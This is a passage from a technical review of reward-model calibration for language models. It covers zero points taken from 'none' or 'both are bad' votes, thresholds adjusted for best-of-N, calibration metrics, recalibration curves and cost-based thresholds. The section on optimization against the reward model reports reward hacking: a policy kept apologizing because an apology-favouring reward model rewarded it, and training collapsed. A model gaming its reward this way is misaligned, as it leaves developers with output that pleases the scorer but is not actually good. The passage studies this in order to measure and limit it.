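Rho and Lee counter the selection effect by demanding a higher score when the system has drawn more samples. Let F(t) be the share of responses to hard prompts that score at most t. If the responses are independent, the highest of N scores at most t with probability [F(t)]^N. The threshold τ solves

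[F(τ)]^N = F(0),

so the best of N responses passes τ as often as a single response passes zero. If the solution is negative, they use zero.

Suppose 0.5% of responses to hard prompts score above zero. The best of 32 responses then scores above zero 15% of the time. To bring that rate back to 0.5%, the developer needs a threshold that only about 0.016% of individual responses exceed.

Best of mini-N in-loop uses this threshold while generating responses in batches. After each batch, it compares the best response so far with the threshold for the total number drawn. If the response passes, the procedure returns it. Otherwise it draws another batch, and after the last one it can decline to answer. Because each check has its own chance of error, two equal batches accept a response to a hard prompt about 0.75% of the time in this example, rather than 0.5%.

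To find hard prompts, Rho and Lee generated 150 responses to each of 500 prompts and tested whether the policy's success rate was below 5%. At the significance level they chose, a prompt counted as hard only if at most one of its 150 responses scored above zero. The resulting thresholds were 0.26 for four samples, 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32.

This calibration uses only the reward model's own scores, not human labels. If the model overrates most of the bad responses to a prompt, the prompt doesn't count as hard, and the thresholds don't reflect those errors. The thresholds also depend on a few extreme scores. If 99.5% of scores are at most zero, only about one response in 3,200 exceeds the threshold for 16 samples, so 21 hard prompts with 150 responses each would contain about one.

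### A test on film reviews

Rho and Lee tested the method on IMDB film reviews. They trained Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model from Google, to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier, used in place of human judgment, scored each continuation from −1 to 1, and any score above zero counted as acceptable.

The annotators were simulated too. For each of 12,000 openings taken from negative reviews, the researchers generated two continuations, added Gumbel noise to their sentiment scores and to a score of zero for "none", then recorded the highest-scoring option as the choice. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices and kept the rest for evaluation.

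With ordinary best-of-N and a threshold of zero, false acceptances rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32, while the mean sentiment score also improved. Two batches of 16 with the adjusted thresholds reduced them to 63, a drop of 70%. The mean sentiment score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. The full results show the cost more clearly:

| Method | Acceptable, returned | Unacceptable, returned | Unacceptable, withheld | Acceptable, withheld |
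|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, threshold 0 | 1,539 | 210 | 177 | 74 |
| Two batches of 16, adjusted thresholds | 1,053 | 63 | 336 | 548 |
| Two batches of 16, threshold 0 | 1,510 | 225 | 192 | 73 |

The adjusted thresholds prevented 147 false acceptances but withheld an additional 474 acceptable responses, about three for each error avoided. The share of acceptable responses that the system returned fell from 95.4% to 65.7%. This tradeoff is worthwhile if returning a bad answer does more than about three times as much harm as withholding a good one. The mean score does not reflect this loss. It probably includes responses that the system would have withheld, since excluding them should have raised the mean.

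The version with a threshold of zero is meant for speed. It cut the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds but had slightly more false acceptances than best-of-32.

Rho and Lee describe a test set of 1,000 prompts, but each row of their results adds up to 2,000, so 210 false acceptances could be 21% or 10.5% of cases. False acceptances rose from 104 to 210, but the number of answers that passed the threshold probably rose too, so the increase doesn't show that returned answers became less reliable. Rho and Lee also compare the adjusted thresholds only with a threshold of zero. A single higher threshold for best-of-32 might have given a similar trade-off.

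The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a useful zero point from choices with an outside option, and that the selection effect appears with a trained model. It can't show much about human annotators. The simulated choices follow the formula exactly, with independent noise, so near-copies cause none of the trouble described above. "None" also has a score of zero for every prompt, so the experiment never tests a standard that varies between prompts. The noise is so large relative to the scores that a simulated annotator would pick one of the two continuations 42% of the time even if both had the lowest possible score. Judging whether a film review sounds positive is also much simpler than judging whether medical advice is safe.

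### "Neither" and "both are bad"

Annotators have already produced many labels that reject every candidate, but developers have often discarded them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators compared each pair of responses. They could choose one of six degrees of preference or "Neither response is valid". They could not choose a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences. The researchers left the "neither" labels out of the released data.

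*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a larger successor with over 40,000 samples, went further and removed every sample that received even one "neither" label. If each of four annotators independently had a 10% chance of giving a pair this label, the rule would remove 34% of such pairs. Filtering this way makes the comparisons cleaner, but it removes the examples that could teach a reward model to recognize when every candidate is bad.

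HelpSteer2-Preference reserves the "neither" label for responses so bad that picking a winner is pointless. Even if the researchers had kept these labels, a score above zero would only have meant that a response wasn't hopeless, which is a much lower standard than being good enough to send. The wording of the outside option determines what zero means, so a developer who wants zero to mean "acceptable" has to ask annotators whether the responses are acceptable.

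Chatbot Arena has collected such judgments on a much larger scale. Its voters can choose either response, a tie, or "both are bad". *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes that earlier rankings counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. Counting a "both are bad" vote the same way discards its information about absolute quality.

Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, use these votes as an anchor. They trained language models on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to read a prompt and predict a score for each of 130 chatbots on it. To fix the level, they imagine a fictitious "bad" chatbot with a score of zero. For chatbots A and B with scores β_A and β_B, the probabilities are

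P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + exp(β_A) + exp(β_B)) and

P(A wins) = exp(β_A) / (exp(β_A) + λ exp(β_B) + 1),

where λ is at least 1 and controls how common ties are. B's chance of winning has the same form, and a tie takes the remaining probability. With λ = 1 there are no ties, and the formulas are the same as Rho and Lee's for two responses. With scores of 1 and −0.5 and λ = 1.5, A wins 59% of the time and B 11%, 7% of votes are ties, and 23% are "both are bad", the same share as "none" in the earlier example.

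These scores rate chatbots, not individual responses. They can predict that every chatbot will probably do badly on a prompt, which helps in deciding where to send it, but they can't show whether a given response is one of that chatbot's better ones.

The anchor also moves over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. Voters saw the models' names only after voting. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall, and for the same pair of models their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend, so voters still agreed on which model was better even as they rejected both more often.

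The share rose in all fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. If both responses in a pair have the same score, Rho and Lee's formula turns these shares into scores of 1.0 and 0.5, a drop of half a point even though the models stayed the same.

Chen and colleagues found that the trend remained when they controlled for prompt type, prompt difficulty and changes to the website. It also appeared among votes from the same network address over time, so new voters can't explain all of it. Newcomers were also harsher from their first vote. It's unclear from the votes whether people's standards rose or they noticed more mistakes, and the log doesn't include the text needed to compare identical prompts.

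A developer who pools "none" labels from several years therefore mixes different standards. Chen and colleagues propose keeping some unchanged models in the evaluation as a reference. For each of eighteen models, they estimated each month's shift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Subtracting the shift restores a fixed standard, but a developer may prefer the current standard if users really expect more now.

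### Older searches for a zero point

Psychologists faced the same problem long before language models. L. L. Thurstone, who proposed the 1927 model of comparisons, mentions in *The Measurement of Value* an experiment that located the zero point of a utility scale and showed that subjective values are additive. He and Lyle Jones published a method based on this idea in 1957. Jones, Shuford and Bock returned to the problem in 1960 in *A rational origin obtained by the method of contingent paired comparisons*.

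If the values of items add up, the zero point can be found by scoring two items both separately and as a bundle. An offset shared by all the scores is counted once in the bundle's score but twice in the sum of the separate scores. Suppose comparisons give a pen a score of 3, a book 4, and the two together 5. The offset is then 3 + 4 − 5 = 2, so the true values are 1 for the pen, 2 for the book and 3 for both. Zero means that a person is indifferent between having the item and not having it. Reward modeling can't easily use this method because responses to a prompt don't add up this way. For example, combining two half-right answers about a dose doesn't produce a right one.

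Market researchers found a method closer to the outside option. In best-worst scaling, also called MaxDiff, people see four or five items at a time and mark the most and least important. The answers give only relative scores. *Anchoring Maximum Difference Scaling Against a Threshold* (Lattery, 2010) illustrates the problem with two people who rank the items identically, although one finds every item important and the other finds none important.

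Jordan Louviere, who invented MaxDiff, suggested asking after each question whether all, some or none of the items shown are important. The analyst then treats the threshold of importance as an extra item with a score of zero. Orme (2009), in *Anchored Scaling in MaxDiff Using Dual Response*, tested this on 24 features of fast-food drive-throughs. After a first survey had ranked them, he showed the 12 best to one group and the 12 worst to another, a difference in quality that relative scores alone can't show.

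The extra question took about three seconds. With it, the 12 best features all scored above the 12 worst, and the new scores closely matched those from the first survey (R² = 0.95). This result is better evidence than the film reviews that an anchor works with human judges, although each group had only 54 people and rating drive-throughs is an easy task. Orme still calls the scores "anchored" rather than "absolute", because people differ in what they consider important.

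An early procedure in Lattery's study used the answers "all" and "none" but ignored "some". It gave the right pattern of positive and negative scores for only 50 of 163 people. When the analysis also used "some" to place the best item above zero and the worst below it, the number rose to 162.

A developer could make the same mistake with a reward model by using the ordinary pairwise loss when the annotator picks a response and adding a separate term only for "none". Training could then keep lowering all the scores, because nothing would push their overall level up. Rho and Lee's loss avoids this by also treating the picked response as preferred to "none".

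Lattery compared the follow-up question with a direct method, in which people tick every important item in a list. The direct method labels every item, including those never chosen as best or worst. For a reward model, annotators could similarly pick the best response and then judge separately whether each response is acceptable, as the Safe RLHF annotators did for harm. This takes longer than a single "none" button, but it also labels the responses that weren't picked.

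The threshold differed between the two methods. In 18% to 20% of cases, people counted an item as very important in the follow-up question but didn't tick it in the list, while the reverse happened in only 4% to 5%. Lattery suspects that people were stricter with the list because it showed ten items at once instead of four or five, which gave them more to compare each item with. If annotators behave the same way, changing the number of responses on the screen would move the zero point, even with the same wording and people.

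## Testing calibration and setting a threshold

Acceptability labels or a "none" button can give scores a zero point, but the developer still has to check that the scores measure absolute quality. This requires held-out responses to many different prompts, with each response labeled acceptable or unacceptable on its own. Accuracy on comparisons between responses to the same prompt isn't enough, because it doesn't change when all the scores for a prompt shift by the same amount.

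### Predicted and actual acceptance

If σ(r) is supposed to be the probability that a response is acceptable, the developer can group the labeled responses by predicted probability and count how many in each group the reviewers accepted. A plot of the two is a reliability diagram. This table gives the same information for an invented reward model and 1,000 responses:

| Average predicted probability | Responses | Accepted by reviewers | Share accepted | Gap |
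|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 24 | 8% | 2 points |
| 30% | 200 | 40 | 20% | 10 points |
| 50% | 100 | 35 | 35% | 15 points |
| 70% | 150 | 75 | 50% | 20 points |
| 90% | 250 | 190 | 76% | 14 points |

The model's predictions are too high in every group. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between predicted and observed rates, weighted by the number of responses in each group. Here it is 10.6 percentage points, or 0.106.

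A model with a low ECE isn't necessarily useful. Reviewers accepted 364 of the 1,000 responses, so a model that gave every response a probability of 36.4% would have an ECE of zero, even though it couldn't tell good responses from bad ones. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) warn about this in *Know What You Don't Know* and also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, which is 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and the model in the table scores about 0.175, compared with 0.231 for the constant model.

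Opposite errors on different prompts can also cancel out. For example, a group with a predicted probability of 70% might be half letters, all of them acceptable, and half medical answers, 40% of them acceptable. Overall, 70% of the group is acceptable, so the gap is zero. A separate table for each kind of prompt would show both errors.

### Good and bad responses from different prompts

To test whether scores are comparable across prompts, the developer can pool all the labeled responses and ask how often a random acceptable one scores higher than a random unacceptable one, counting ties as half. This figure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. The earlier example with two good summaries and two dangerous doses gives very different values depending on the offsets:

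| Scores of the good summaries | Scores of the dangerous doses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 and 0.45 | −0.45 and −1.55 | 1 |
| 0.55 and −0.55 | 0.55 and −0.55 | 0.5 |
| −0.45 and −1.55 | 1.55 and 0.45 | 0 |

All three sets of scores fit the annotators' comparisons equally well. Adding the same constant to every score in the pool doesn't change the AUROC, so this test doesn't measure where zero lies.

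Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much quality is lost because reward models' scores aren't comparable across prompts. When their six models picked the top 30% of the HelpSteer responses, a better choice of how many responses to take from each prompt could have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points on a 0-to-4 scale, without changing any model's order within a prompt. Correcting the order as well would have added only 0.035 to 0.055 points. No real model could recover the whole loss, because only one annotator rated each response and the ideal selection exploits the noise in those ratings. Still, nearly all of the loss came from poor comparability across prompts, which accuracy on comparisons within a prompt doesn't measure.

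### Sets with no right answer

The most direct test of a threshold is to give the system sets in which every response is unacceptable and count how often it still returns one. A benchmark that always includes a correct answer can't measure this. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) ran a similar test on Jev, a model that picks an answer from a menu. Jev was right 99% of the time when the menu contained the correct answer, but it chose "none" only 7% of the time when the correct answer was missing.

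When Jev judged each candidate separately as true or false, correct candidates generally got higher scores than incorrect ones. But with the default threshold of 0.5, it accepted more than one candidate on 55 of 200 arithmetic menus. The researchers recommend recalibrating the threshold, since the scores already contain useful information.

A developer needs many all-bad sets to show that false acceptances are rare. If the true rate were 1%, a test with 100 sets would still have a 37% chance of finding no false acceptances. The developer would need about 300 sets without a single false acceptance to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The sets should also be as large as those the system will use, because the best of 32 bad responses is more likely to pass than a single one.

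### What the benchmarks measure

Most benchmarks for reward models test only whether a model correctly ranks responses to the same prompt. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has six parts, and in five of them the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. This is a good test for best-of-N. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance when each model chose among 16 responses on other tasks.

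The sixth part, Ties, comes closer to testing absolute quality. It has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the correct answers. If the correct answers score 2.0, 1.8 and 1.5 and the incorrect ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the gap is 1.0 and the spread is 0.5, so the model passes.

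The model would also pass Ties if all five scores were 10 points lower, since the test depends only on score differences within one prompt. Every prompt has at least one correct answer, so Ties never tests whether a model can reject a whole set of answers.

Ties measures something that the other parts miss. In the 2025 results, the reward model with the highest overall score, 84.1, got 81.2 on Ties, while a judge with an overall score of 80.5 got 90.6. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) and *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) both exclude Ties because it doesn't fit their evaluation format.

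Studies that report the "calibration" of reward models often measure the calibration of preferences. *RewardUQ* (2026) uses the expected calibration error (ECE) of the predicted probability that one response beats another, and *Calibrated Preference Learning* uses the predicted probability that a response is the best of four. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls a group of reward models calibrated if the share of them that prefers a response matches the share of annotators who do. A model can do perfectly on any of these measures even if its scores for each prompt are shifted by an arbitrary constant.

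*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* compares the model's predictions with labels of bad, normal or good for single responses, a test that could detect such offsets. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 26.7% for the underlying language model, 10.6% after training on comparisons and 5.2% after training with quality labels as well.

### When people disagree about quality

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 50 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a metaphor about time, with 15 responses each. They had 25 people, an unusually large number, rate every response from 1 to 5. They then correlated the average human rating with scores from six reward models, four language models used as judges, and 56 language models whose scores were based on how predictable the response was to the model.

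The correlations were notably lower for responses on which the annotators disagreed most and for responses of similar quality. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models learn mostly from examples with clear differences and broad agreement. This may well be true, but a correlation also falls when the ratings vary less, even if the model's errors stay the same size. For example, if a model's errors vary as much as the true ratings, the correlation is 0.71, but it falls to 0.45 among responses whose ratings vary half as much.

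Choosing responses of similar quality narrows the range of ratings. Choosing contested responses probably does too, since a response whose ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5 averages 3. The contested groups were also small, from 15 to 120 of the 750 responses. The results show that scores are a poor guide to small differences among such responses, but not that the models make larger errors on them. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation, so the results also don't test the zero point.

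Even with a perfect model, a threshold of 90% would exclude any poem that half of the reviewers reject, however much the other half like it.

### Fitting a curve after training

If scores are comparable across prompts but have the wrong level or scale, the developer can repair them without retraining the reward model. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to labeled responses:

P(acceptable) = σ(a·r + b).

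The developer chooses a and b to minimize the cross-entropy on the labels. The number b shifts the zero point, and an a below 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. For the reward model in the reliability table, a = 0.82 and b = −0.65 turn predictions of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% into about 8%, 21%, 34%, 51% and 76%, all within about a point of the true shares.

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, without assuming any particular shape. In the table, it would replace each group's prediction with the share that reviewers accepted, because those shares already rise from group to group. If a group had a lower share than the one before it, the method would merge the two. Because of this flexibility, it needs more labels than Platt scaling, which estimates only two numbers. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) found in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* that their model reached its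 best calibration with about 100 labels.

The meaning of a recalibrated score depends on the labels used to fit the calibration curve. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes fitting an isotonic curve to observed win rates, which gives the chance that a response wins a comparison. *WildReward* (2026) applies Platt scaling to the difference between two scores, which gives the chance that the model has picked the better response. Neither curve gives the chance that a response is acceptable.

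### Why one curve can't correct every prompt

A single curve treats equal scores equally, so it can't remove an offset that differs between prompts. Suppose a reward model scores letters 2 points too low and medical answers 2 points too high, and that both are equally common at every score:

| Raw score | Acceptable letters | Acceptable medical answers | Probability from one curve |
|---|---|---|---|
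| 0 | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| 2 | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 88% | 94% |

The curve is perfectly calibrated on the pooled data, but it is wrong for both kinds of prompt. With a threshold of 90%, the system would withhold letters that score 2, although 98% of them are acceptable, and return medical answers that score 4, although only 88% of them are. No other increasing curve can fix this, because it would have to rank a medical answer that scores 2 above a letter that scores 0, even though the letter is more likely to be acceptable.

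The developer could correct these errors by fitting separate curves for letters and medical answers, given labels for both. But if every prompt has its own offset, the developer has no labels for correcting the scores on a new prompt. The developer then has to predict the offset from the prompt and the response, which amounts to training another reward model.

Park and colleagues found this limit in process reward models. They interpret a step's score as the chance that a language model will reach the right answer from there. To measure the true chance, they had the language model continue from the step many times and counted the correct answers. Standard calibration methods, including isotonic regression, worked when a reward model was consistently too optimistic, but typically failed on problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition.

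Their own method retrains the reward model's final layer on the measured success rates from 500 training problems, so the correction can depend on the problem and the step. These are the ECEs for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B when it scored solutions from three language models:

| Language model | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
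| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The error of 0.004 is weak evidence of good calibration, because Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of the AIME problems and always predicting failure would do about as well. If every group of predictions counts equally, recalibration lowers the error for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME only to 0.13, and slightly raises it for the other two models on MATH-500. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026), which tests a related method, likewise finds that recalibration generally helps, except where the original scores were already well calibrated.

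Park and colleagues also used the scores to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a 99% chance of at least one success requires log 0.01 / log(1 − p) attempts, which rounds up to 7 for p = 0.5 and 90 for p = 0.05. The original scores overestimated p so much that the system took about one sample per problem, and Llama-3.2-1B solved 23% of MATH-500. With recalibrated scores, the system used 64% of the 64-sample maximum and solved 46%, compared with 48% when it always used all 64.

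### From costs to a threshold

Once the probabilities are accurate, the threshold follows from the costs of the two possible errors. Let p be the probability that a response is acceptable, c_bad the cost of returning an unacceptable response and c_good the cost of withholding an acceptable one. Returning the response has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_bad, and withholding it p·c_good. Returning is cheaper if

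p / (1 − p) > c_bad / c_good.

If the score r is the log-odds of acceptability, taking logarithms gives

r > ln(c_bad / c_good).

If returning a bad response is nine times as bad as withholding a good one, the threshold is ln 9, or about 2.2. Zero is the right threshold only if the two errors are equally bad.

| Cost of returning a bad response : cost of withholding a good one | Minimum probability | Minimum score |
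|---|---|---|
| 1 : 4 | 20% | −1.39 |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 : 1 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 9 : 1 | 90% | 2.20 |
| 99 : 1 | 99% | 4.60 |

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) uses the 9 : 1 rule in an instruction to language models solving engineering problems. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and "cannot solve" earns 0, so the models should answer only if they are more than 90% confident. The study tests only this threshold, so it can't show whether models would adjust to different penalties.

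Poor calibration makes the rule produce wrong decisions. In the reliability table, the top group has a predicted probability of 90%, so with a penalty of 4 for returning an unacceptable response and 1 for withholding an acceptable one, the system would return all 250 responses. But 60 of them are unacceptable, for a total penalty of 60 × 4 = 240, while withholding the group would have given a penalty of only 190. After Platt scaling, the group's predicted probability is 76%, below the minimum of 80%, so the system withholds it.

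With calibrated scores, a developer can use one reward model for tasks with different stakes, for example with a threshold of 0 for poems and 4.6 for doses. High thresholds require many labels, because among 1,000 responses near the cutoff, the difference between 98% and 99% acceptable is only ten responses. If the system uses best-of-N, the developer should also fit and test the curve on the winning responses, because a curve fitted to single samples can overestimate how often they are acceptable. Another solution is to use the threshold adjusted for N.

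### New prompts and new policies

Calibration holds only for the kind of data the developer measured it on. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that reward models often get worse when the subject, difficulty or reasoning format changes. Park and colleagues found that, before recalibration, the ECE for R1-Qwen-7B's solutions was more than four times as high on AIME as on MATH-500.

Some properties of a threshold may carry over to new data better than others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that a threshold that kept 30% of responses on one dataset kept about half on another. They also fitted a threshold to limit the share of selected responses rated below 2. On new data, this share stayed within five percentage points of its original value for four of the six models. This result is more reassuring for a developer who mainly wants to keep out bad responses, though the other two models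 did worse.

A change of policy causes an additional problem for process reward models, because the chance of reaching the right answer depends on which model continues the solution. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) splits the error into two parts:

score − q₂ = (score − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂),

where q₁ is the chance of success with the policy that produced the training labels and q₂ the chance with the new policy. If the score is 0.8, q₁ is 0.7 and q₂ is 0.4, the total error is 0.4, of which 0.3 comes from the change of policy. Even a perfect reward model for the old policy would have this part of the error. The acceptability of a finished response doesn't depend on who wrote it, but a new policy can still make kinds of mistakes that the reward model has never seen.

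### Optimization against the reward model

Reinforcement learning also pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses with apologies. The policy kept apologizing because this was rewarded, and training collapsed.

The standard way to measure this effect, from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), is to score the same responses with a separate reference model. The gap between the score that training maximizes and the reference score shows how far the policy is exploiting the reward model's quirks (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, 2025). With stronger optimization, the training score can keep rising while true preference levels off or falls, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*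 (2026). A response with a score of 2.2 may then have much less than a 90% chance of being acceptable, even if the curve was accurate before training.

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration during training. Their reward model reads a solution to a math problem and gives the probability that the final answer is correct. They fitted a Platt curve on 1,024 labeled solutions from other language models, froze it, and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 100 steps. Over the 25,600 solutions that the policy produced, the ECE was 0.074. A judge built on the same language model as the reward model and calibrated the same way had an ECE of 0.141. The gap between reward and true accuracy stayed stable during training, and the policy's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as with rewards from the answer key.

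So a fixed curve can stay accurate through a short training run. But in a separate run on 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed at first, the predicted probability of a correct answer averaged 28%, and only 17% of the answers were correct. All-bad groups are most common on these problems, and a threshold matters most there. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the reward model. They tested one small policy on math, so longer runs or open-ended tasks could easily cause more drift.

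### How often to recalibrate

No study here establishes a general schedule for updates, but two suggest that updating at intervals can be enough. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model on its original comparisons during reinforcement learning, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is more likely to produce. In theory, the reward model should be retrained after every policy update, but in experiments on summarization and chatbots, retraining after every k updates was enough to improve significantly on standard methods. Retraining corrects the reward model for the new policy's responses but doesn't give its scores a zero point, because the data are still comparisons.

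In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a policy proposes ways to improve other language models, and a reward model predicts how well each proposal would work. Between segments of training, the researchers carry out some of the current policy's highest-rated proposals and add the results to the records from which the reward model predicts. Checking the highest-rated proposals makes sense because exploitation should appear there first.

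*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* suggests continuous recalibration during deployment. A simple version is for reviewers to regularly label a random sample of the responses that passed the threshold. If 90% should be acceptable, a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so a drop to 80% would usually be visible. Measuring the rate to within one point takes about 3,600 labels. Reviewers should also label some of the withheld responses, since downward drift in the scores makes the system withhold good answers without causing false acceptances.
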